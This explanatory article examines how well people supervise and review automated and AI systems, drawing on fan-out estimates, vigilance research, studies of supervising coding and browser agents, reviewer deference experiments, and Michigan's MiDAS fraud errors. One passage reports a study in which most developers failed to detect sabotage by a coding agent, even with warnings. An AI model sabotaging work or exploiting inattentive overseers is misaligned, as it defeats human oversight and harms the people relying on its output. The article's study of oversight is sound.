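Research on people who operate several robots offers a rough estimate, called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They compare this with the effort of each intervention, usually measured as time:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time unattended}}{\text{time per intervention}} + 1$$

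If a case can run for 90 seconds unattended and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 90/30 + 1 = 4. The supervisor spends 30 seconds on each case while the other three run unattended, and gets through all four in two minutes.

This works perfectly only if no two cases need attention at the same time. Each of the four needs attention a quarter of the time. If their needs are independent, then 32% of the time no case needs attention, 42% of the time exactly one does, and 26% of the time two or more do.

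Even 26% is optimistic, because it assumes that every case gets help immediately. A waiting case still needs attention, which makes further overlaps more likely. The table below accounts for waiting. It assumes that the supervisor handles one case at a time, and that unattended periods average 90 seconds and interventions 30 seconds, both varying randomly.

| Cases per supervisor | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Share of time two or more cases need attention | Average wait for the supervisor |
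|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 12% | 8 seconds |
| 3 | 65% | 31% | 18 seconds |
| 4 | 79% | 52% | 31 seconds |
| 6 | 95% | 84% | 70 seconds |

With four cases, the average wait is as long as the intervention itself. In the benefits call, that wait alone would be long enough for the caller to hang up.

Waiting for a supervisor does less damage when the system can pause, which is much easier for a robot than for a phone call. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator looking after ten robots that are learning manual tasks would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. At the top of that range, two or more robots would need help at once about 4% of the time if their needs were independent. The paper warns that such averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot might wait, and suggests pausing only the robot that needs help while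 the others continue.

Olsen and Goodrich also caution that their equation "does not tell the whole story". Interventions take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. The time a robot can run unattended depends on more than its ability. Designers can lengthen it by making the robot slower, and an operator who doesn't trust the robot will step in sooner. It can also be hard to tell when performance has dropped. A robot may be getting closer to its target while heading into a dead end, much as an AI may hold a smooth conversation based on a misunderstanding.

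Researchers still use the estimate to plan experiments. In *FleetScape* (2026), each drone needed an intervention about every 263 seconds, and interventions took between 5 and 51 seconds. Half of the interventions were quick take-offs after charging, so the formula gives between 9 and 12 drones per pilot. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises an earlier experiment in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight.

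### Problems nobody has noticed

The basic formula leaves out the time before the operator realises that a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added that time and the time spent in a queue to the length of each intervention. In the example with 90 and 30 seconds, if each problem goes unnoticed for 30 seconds, each intervention takes 60 seconds instead of 30, and the fan-out drops from 4 to 2.5.

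To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones through changing missions. On average, the drones waited 264 seconds for the operator to notice a problem, 35 seconds in a queue, and 82 seconds while the operator worked on the problem. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions matter more than the seconds. Including the delays lowered the estimated number of drones one person could handle by 36% to 67%.

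The most automated of the four software versions had the smallest reduction, 36%. In that version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The version that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes did badly in the harder missions, because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and missed drones that needed help. Only three people used each version, so these comparisons are tentative, but they show how a helpful display can draw attention away from the cases it is meant to protect.

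Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the supervisor in the example could handle three cases but not four.

### One supervisor, four calls

The vendor Sanas says that one supervisor can oversee up to four live AI conversations. Its product was available only by invitation in November 2026, and Foroudian's article gives no error rates or waiting times to support the claim. The formula in the example above also gives four, but only if each call can safely run for 90 seconds without attention. A wrong answer on a medical or banking line could do harm much sooner.

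A ratio of four calls to one supervisor looks doubtful on reading speed alone. A conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, so four calls produce 600. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the average adult's silent reading speed for English non-fiction as 238 words a minute. At that speed, a supervisor could read all of one call and a little over half of another. Listening to four calls at once is even less realistic.

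The supervisor therefore has to rely on the product's alerts to choose which call to follow. If the supervisor looks only at calls with alerts, the arrangement is closer to escalation than to live supervision and, like escalation, leaves nobody watching when the software makes a mistake without a warning sign. Waymo's much higher ratio of about 43 cars to each agent is not comparable, because its agents do not watch the cars continuously.

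Programmers who supervise AI coding agents have settled on similar numbers without using a formula. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, most of whom ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. One delegated small, isolated jobs across 20 sessions. A coding agent can wait until its supervisor has time to answer a question, so a developer can safely supervise more agents than a call centre supervisor can supervise calls. Even so, the developers failed to notice some stalled agents and lost track of which session was doing what.

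### Why attention fades

A supervisor with few enough cases may still stop paying attention. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. The task imitated the work of wartime radar operators. Sessions lasted two hours, but volunteers began missing more of the jumps within the first half hour.

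Errors are also rare when people supervise reliable software. Suppose calls last three minutes and the AI makes a serious mistake in one call out of 200. A supervisor watching four calls at a time sees 80 calls an hour and, on average, one mistake every two and a half hours. If a better model makes a mistake in only one call out of 1,000, the supervisor sees one every twelve and a half hours, so many supervisors will finish a shift without seeing any. The better model protects callers, but it makes each remaining error harder for supervisors to catch.

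The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves people with the hardest cases and without the easy ones that kept them in practice. When the system fails, the operator must take over a difficult case with rusty skills and little idea of what has just happened. Bainbridge also pointed out that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it. The EDPS quotes her conclusion that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

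That conclusion is too strong for some jobs. A call centre employee may easily notice that the AI has misheard a name, even if the AI is better at finding the right form. The argument is more convincing where the supervisor would have to redo the work to check it, or where the system acts faster than anyone can follow.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency, which means not checking automation enough. They found that it appears mainly when people have several competing tasks. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. Someone who only watches one automated system may do fairly well, but a supervisor who also answers calls, trains new staff or handles complaints will tend to neglect the system that seems to be working.

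A nominal supervisor may contribute little to safety. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the EDPS, the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car, had been watching a television show on her phone. She had only one car to supervise and could have braked at any time. The NTSB blamed her distraction for the failure to act in time, but it also found that Uber's system did not adequately ensure that she was paying attention.

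### People supervising AI agents

Recent studies have examined live supervision of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little help. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, for whom watching an agent in real time was one of four ways to supervise it. The developers also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people supervised the agent less closely as they gained confidence in it. Repeated requests for permission became tiresome, and several participants skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it was too long.

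*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could read the agent's log, watch the browser live and take it over. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three of the participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two people noticed this, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

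The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when given a checklist of requirements and assumptions, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The agent can execute a step badly even when its plan is sensible, and a summary of the plan may hide the error.

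For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the checklist to the agent's full log. Participants used it for half their tasks and a standard interface for the other half.

| Result | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on the agent's answers | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
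| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped people find errors about 15% faster, although with so few participants chance could explain the difference. It made almost no difference to accuracy. Judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Correct verdicts rose from 35 to 37 out of 48 only because people stopped rejecting right answers. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, perhaps because the checklist marked requirements with green ticks even when the agent's log was mistaken. The participants were reviewing finished tasks, so a live supervisor with less time might benefit more from the speed, but would have the same reason to trust the ticks.

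*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a larger experiment, that confidence was a poor guide. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced defective code. Some defects caused an automatic check to fail, while other, silent defects passed the checks and left no outward sign. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

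Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who found a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who didn't, and they spent 62% of that time without typing, compared with 43% for the others. They may have been reading or thinking. An employer who judges supervisors by clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward the ones who check least.

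### Alerts, planted errors and shorter shifts

Alerts are the most common remedy for inattention, and they work well when the warning is clear. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily identified defects when a check failed. But people can ignore warnings. Long and colleagues describe another study, of more than 100 developers, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't given the alerts much thought.

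False alarms may explain some of this. Suppose ten of every 1,000 calls go wrong, and alerts catch nine of them but also fire on 5% of the other 990. The supervisor gets about 59 alerts, of which only nine are real. After a few dozen false alarms, the supervisor may be tempted to dismiss the next alert without reading the transcript. Raising the alert threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real problems.

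Dashboards can help a supervisor keep track of more work without making the supervision better. Long and colleagues tested a dashboard that showed 16 developers what each of their coding agents was doing and which ones needed an answer. The peak number of agents each developer ran at once rose from an average of 2.3 to 3.3, and developers completed 63% more small coding jobs per minute. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A manager who sees the higher output might give each supervisor more agents, which would use up any attention the dashboard had saved.

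Because real errors are rare, managers can plant test errors for supervisors to catch. If the supervisor with 80 calls an hour also gets one planted error an hour, every shift will include errors to find. Managers can also use planted errors to measure detection, because they know how many they planted. A supervisor who catches 60 out of 100 probably catches between 50% and 70% of similar real errors. In a call centre, the planted errors would have to appear in simulated calls, since nobody should deliberately give a real caller a wrong answer.

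The coding experiment gives some idea of what planted errors might achieve. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, including any defects they had missed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards, though practice may account for part of the gain. The benefit of a single visible failure seems to have been short-lived. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the true difference may be much smaller, but the result suggests that an occasional test won't keep supervisors alert for a whole shift.

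Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating supervisors to protect their attention, training them to recognise signs of fatigue, and building points of friction into the software. The evidence for rotation and shorter shifts comes mainly from older vigilance research, and nobody seems to have measured well how much either helps people who supervise AI. Mackworth's results suggest turns of less than half an hour. Shorter turns mean more handovers, and at each one the new supervisor has to catch up on several conversations already under way. If a handover takes two minutes and turns last 20, keeping the outgoing supervisor on until the new one has caught up requires 10% more supervisor time. Rotating people between supervising the AI and taking calls themselves would also address Bainbridge's concern about lost practice.

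Organisations can also give supervisors more time by delaying the system's action. The 30-second veto in the drone simulation is one example, but it would have been too short for the supervisor of the benefits call, who needed 35 seconds. A benefits office could easily hold a written refusal for a day. On the phone, the AI could tell the caller that a person will confirm the answer by text message within the hour, so that the supervisor can still correct it after the caller hangs up.

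## How often reviewers catch the system's mistakes

Someone who checks a finished recommendation has more time than a supervisor on a live call, but may still accept a wrong recommendation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside each image. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 images. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

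Part of that drop reflects the help people got from correct suggestions, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones. A more useful comparison is with the suggestions themselves, which were right for 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. Over all 40 images, the very experienced radiologists got about 71% right. The inexperienced ones got about 62% right, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion.

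Radiologists can also trust software too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent. If both are based on the same blurred patch in an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings.

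### Half-corrected marks

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people correct a mistake less often when they think a machine made it. The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their plan in advance. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student's answers to a five-part exercise, a list showing which answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly labelled the mark as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

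| Proposed mark | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance from the fair mark, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the mark of 5 unchanged would be three points off. On average, the teachers removed only 36% to 54% of that error, although they could work out the fair mark by counting the right answers. Their failure to correct the rest seems a bigger problem than the label.

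The study's main result is that when the mark was too harsh, the distance from the fair mark was 22% larger under the AI label. That figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics. The plain averages in the table differ by only 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, though the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

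If the same pattern holds in a benefits office, reviewers would be least likely to correct the system's decisions when they are too harsh on the claimant. But the teachers were marking an imaginary student's work in a survey, for a €0.50 donation to charity, and might take more care with a real student.

The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some margins of error overlap. They explain the main result by suggesting that teachers saw the harsh AI as competent, which is doubtful because teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both versions of the experiment.

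People may simply stay close to any number they see first. In a medical experiment led by Gaube, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, wrong advice made participants less accurate whatever its label.

### Correcting the wrong cases

Reviewers can be active and still make decisions worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict the percentile ranks of American high school students in a national maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70% of test takers. Participants saw a short profile of each student and chose whether a statistical model or another person would give them a recommendation. They knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles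 on average.

Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it. Being able to adjust it raised the share of choices in the model's favour from 66% to 73%. It also made participants more confident in their predictions, but their average error rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

These reviewers changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't rubber-stamping, but they had trouble choosing which ones to change. They changed 60% of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles off, and 64% of the rest. When they did change one of the worst, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others.

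The likely reason is that participants knew nothing about a student that wasn't also available to the model. A student who ranked 30 percentiles from the prediction had probably done unusually well or badly for someone with that profile, and nothing on the screen would show it. Participants also never found out how accurate their predictions had been, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. The same is often true in real offices, where nobody tells a caseworker how a rejected applicant would have turned out.

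### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also accept advice more readily about some people than about others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied this in three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants in total. Participants received an algorithm's or a human expert's prediction of a teacher's performance, which contradicted other evidence about the teacher.

In the first two experiments, people followed the algorithm's predictions no more than the expert's. But in the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and whether it came from the algorithm or the expert again made no significant difference. This is selective agreement, which means accepting advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't.

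The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective agreement. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public for other reasons.

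*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Green and Chen had found a similar pattern in an American setting. People followed an algorithm more when it predicted a high risk of reoffending for a black defendant or a low risk for a white one.

An average correction rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and reviewers correct 60 of the refusals in the first group and 30 in the second. The overall correction rate is 45%, but people in the second group are nearly twice as likely to be left with a wrong refusal (70% against 40%).

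### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that reviewers can resist a faulty system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on its child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a call, which sends a social worker to visit the family. Since August 2016, software has given most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home is 18 or more, the software labels the call a mandatory screen-in. A worker can still decline to send anyone if a supervisor approves.

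A technical fault caused the software to calculate some scores from wrong data, often zeros in place of real records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

Workers screened in 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but 57% of those given the label by mistake. The 66% includes these mistakes, so the gap in screen-in rates between correctly and wrongly labelled calls was more than nine percentage points.

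Workers did even better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers' visits supported these decisions, as more than half of the screened-in families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other screened-in families in that range.

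The workers took the software into account. They screened in 71% of calls that warranted the mandatory label after the launch, up from 58% before it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that the way workers followed the software would widen racial gaps, or that their response to high-risk cases depended on how poor the family's neighbourhood was.

However, most families with a wrong mandatory label still got a visit. Many of the scoring errors were small, so some of those families may have been at fairly high risk anyway. "Wrong" here means only that the score differed from what the software should have calculated, and even a correct score can be a bad prediction.

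Workers could correct for the fault without noticing it. They had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records in the original database, where the information was right. Someone who relies partly on such evidence will tend to make decisions closer to what the correct score would suggest, even if they don't suspect the displayed score is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these workers had learned to make decisions before the software was introduced. New staff who have always had a score may find it harder to do without one.

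### An assistant that quotes its evidence

Software can also make its own mistakes easier to find. Only 6% of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Los Angeles Superior Court. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court can rule against them in a default judgment, and court staff are often the only people who check whether the company suing has met the legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case.

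Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, they found defects serious enough that the court should not have granted it. They then built an assistant that checks whether a case meets each of seven requirements and quotes the passages in the court papers that support its answer. The reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

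In a trial with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 6% more accurate and 26% faster on average across the requirements. Errors fell most, by 62%, in checking the balance of the debt. Readers can reconstruct those errors from the published rates.

| Checking the balance, 204 reviews | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims that students rejected | 26 | 9 |
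| Defects that students missed | 3 | 2 |
| Total errors | 29 | 11 |

Nearly all of this improvement came from rejecting fewer valid claims, which helps the company more than the defendant. The assistant clearly helped defendants on another requirement. Students with it caught 17 of 18 cases in which the company asked for more money than its original complaint allowed, compared with 11 of 18 without it. Students with the assistant also caught nine of 11 defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether, compared with eight of 11 without it, which is too close to show a difference.

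Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong answers on requirements that students without it had judged correctly. They were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although these differences were not statistically significant.

The quotations probably help because checking a quoted sentence takes much less time than searching for it in a case file, which averages 55 pages. They are less useful if the assistant has missed a page, because the reviewer would still have to search the file for what was left out.

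The students had ten minutes per case, which made the trial easier than the real job in one respect, but they were new to the work, while court staff may have handled hundreds of cases. If time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as met, which could favour the faster group when a case was defective.

### Why some reviewers do better

| Reviewers | What they could check | Freedom to disagree | What they did with wrong outputs |
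|---|---|---|---|
| Greek teachers | The student's answers, already marked right or wrong | Complete | Removed about half of the error |
| Participants in Zurich | Only the profile that the model also used | Complete | Corrected the largest errors least |
| Hotline workers in Allegheny County | The call and the original records | Needed approval to decline a mandatory screen-in | Followed wrong scores less often than right ones |
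| Law students with the assistant | The court papers, with quotations | Complete | Caught most mistakes |

Authority to disagree doesn't explain these differences. The hotline workers were the only reviewers who sometimes needed permission to disagree, yet they resisted the system's errors better than the participants in Zurich, who could change anything. Reviewers need some authority to correct a decision, but it doesn't help them recognise which decisions are wrong.

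Whether reviewers have independent information explains more about how often they catch mistakes. The hotline workers and law students could consult original records, while the participants in Zurich could only reread the profile. But the teachers had all the information they needed and still left much of the error uncorrected, so access to information isn't enough if reviewers don't use it.

Reviewers may fail to correct the system's mistakes partly because of the effort involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Requiring a written explanation for every override but none for an approval therefore makes errors harder to correct. It would be fairer to ask for a short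 reason in both cases, at least for a random sample.

Time also matters, because original records are of little use to a reviewer who doesn't have time to read them. None of these four studies varied the time limit, so they can't show how much time reviewers need.

Whether reviewers see the system's assessment before or after making their own judgement also affects how often they catch its mistakes. Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI. In the first of two experiments, with 150 participants, the AI was right about two defendants and wrong about one. One group saw its assessment before giving their own judgement, and the other group saw it afterwards. People judged less accurately when they saw a wrong assessment first, probably because they used it as an anchor and adjusted too little from it. Buçinca and colleagues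 found a similar effect when people chose ingredients for healthier meals, though judging first did not remove the bias entirely.

Reviewers take longer when they have to decide a case themselves before seeing the system's answer. An office could require this for only a random share of cases. If checking a recommendation takes 4 minutes and deciding from scratch takes 15, doing one case in ten from scratch raises the average from 4 minutes to 5.1. This keeps reviewers in practice and shows how often they disagree with the system when they haven't seen its answer, but it doesn't directly protect the other nine cases.

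### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS that could determine that someone had committed fraud and impose a penalty without anyone checking. The state introduced it to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and examined cases going back as far as 2007.

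Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 53,633 cases were flagged as fraud. The agency then reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. It later reviewed cases in which employees had played some part.

| Date | How the agency had made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
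|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures: the agency overturned 43,928 of 62,784 fraud findings, or 70%, as MIRS News Service reported.

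One calculation caused many of the errors. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over its 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits, the calculation assigned them about $460 for every week of the quarter. They therefore appeared to be secretly working while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method as proof that someone had worked in a particular week.

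Employees didn't always catch mistakes caused by averaging wages. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), averaged wages account for 72% of the reversals among cases with some staff involvement. An employee who looked at the same average would have had no more reason to doubt it than the programmers had. Weekly wage records from employers could have exposed the mistake, but the agency says employers were often reluctant to provide them. Another 15% of the reversals followed new information from claimants, which suggests that a phone call before the accusation would have prevented some of these reversals.

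A reversal didn't always mean the claimant had been entitled to the benefits. The agency said in August that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the May figures, because without weekly wages the agency often couldn't show that someone had worked while claiming. The August statement also covers the computer-only cases, which may explain part of the difference.

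The difference between the 85% and 44% error rates may not be due to the investigators, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to send them. If the referred cases had stronger evidence to begin with, fewer of them would have been wrong even if the investigators had approved everything.

The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so false accusations that investigators dropped do not appear in the figures. Suppose that investigators received 1,000 accusations, of which 850 were wrong, the same share as in the computer-only cases. If they dropped 732 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, they would have caught 86% of the errors, yet 118 of the remaining 268 accusations, or 44%, would still be wrong. The published 44% is therefore consistent with investigators catching most of the errors or none of them.

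The agency's categories are unclear. In May, it counted about 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement", which could mean anything from a single click to a full investigation. By August, it counted 22,589 cases that had gone to an investigator, although the total number under review had grown.

The state stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015 and said only trained staff would make such findings. But in May 2016, John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal group, told Michigan Public (2016) that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". The agency later replaced its leadership, created an investigations division, began rewriting its letters to claimants and said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. People it had accused also won a $20 million settlement, about seven years after the computer-only findings ended. Bridge Michigan reports that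 the state has awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace the system.

### Reading an override rate

An override rate has some of the same problems as Michigan's 44%, because it does not show whether reviewers changed the right cases. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and reviewers change 20 of them, an override rate of 2%. Suppose also that someone later establishes the right answer to every case, as in the table below.

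| Wrong decisions by the software | Overrides that fixed an error | Overrides that created one | Share of errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% | 36 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 10% | 180 |

The same 2% override rate could come from a good system with a perfect reviewer, a good system that the reviewer makes worse, or a bad system with a mostly passive reviewer. If the system made 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, an office would still need to find out whether the reviewers fixed more errors than they created. If it made 200, the office would know that a 2% override rate is too low, because at least 180 people would have a wrong decision even if every override were correct.

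A high rate can mislead too. The participants in Zurich changed 63% of the recommendations and made the predictions worse overall.

Officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues see this as a sign of excessive compliance, because only 18% of the prisoners classed as high-risk go on to reoffend. Officials may well be too compliant, but these two figures aren't enough to show it. A high-risk label can be reasonable even if most of the prisoners who receive it don't reoffend. If 9% of all prisoners reoffended, for example, a group with a rate of 18% would have twice the average risk. The 3.2% also appears to cover every risk level, while the 18% covers only the highest.

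The same caution applies to Utah's acne pilot, where clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations, an override rate below 4%. How to interpret that rate depends on how carefully the clinicians checked the recommendations.

A good audit establishes the right answer for a random sample of cases, including both outputs that reviewers approved and outputs they overrode. It then reports the share of wrong outputs that reviewers corrected and the share of right outputs that they wrongly changed. If reviewers also record a judgement before seeing the output, the audit can separate errors caused by deferring to the system (automation bias) from errors reviewers would have made anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure proposed by Goddard and colleagues, which counts how often people abandon a correct first judgement for the system's wrong answer.

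Suppose reviewers judge 100 cases on their own and then see the system's output, which is wrong every time. They judge 80 cases correctly at first but keep the right answer in only 60. Their final score is 60%, but the output misled them in only 20 cases. The other 20 errors were there from the start, so warning reviewers about automation bias would not prevent them, but better training or better records might.

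Such audits need many cases when the software is rarely wrong. If it is wrong 2% of the time, an office has to establish the right answer in about 5,000 cases to find 100 errors, and even then the estimated catch rate could be off by ten percentage points. The office could get 100 known errors much sooner by planting them, as in the tests for live supervisors, but somebody would have to remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a real applicant.

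## What happens when staff are stretched

Even reviewers who are good at catching mistakes need time to look for them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as an inequality:

$$V \times L \le C$$

*V* is the number of cases that need review in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each case needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. An office with 200 cases a day at six minutes each needs 1,200 minutes of reviewer time. Three reviewers can supply that if each has 400 minutes a day for reviews. If one of them is ill, the office has only 800 minutes and can't give every case the six minutes it needs.

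| What the office does | Result each day |
|---|---|
| Keeps the six-minute review and lets cases wait | The backlog grows by about 67 cases |
| Keeps the six-minute review and meets its deadlines | About 67 cases go out unreviewed |
| Reviews every case on time | Each review takes four minutes instead of six |

The shorter review is the hardest of these to detect, because the office still records 200 completed reviews. A backlog is visible, but it can outlast the shortage. After ten days it would reach about 670 cases, and the third reviewer's return would not reduce it, because three reviewers have just enough time for each day's new cases. In practice, they would fall behind even without an absence, because cases arrive unevenly, as the Erlang C example showed for emergency calls.

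### A shorter look

The best evidence on shorter reviews comes from American patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. Naito cites research by the law professors Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, who followed examiners through their promotions and found that they then searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less likely to be valid. Following the same examiners over time is more convincing than comparing fast examiners with slow ones. But a promotion can also change other things, such as how closely a senior colleague checks the examiner's work.

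The examiners erred toward granting patents, which is often less work than rejecting them. To reject an application, an examiner usually has to find an earlier invention and explain why it matters. Similarly, someone who reviews an automated decision can approve it with a click but has to build a case to reject it. Reviewers who are short of time will therefore probably approve more of the software's output, whether it is a payment or a refusal.

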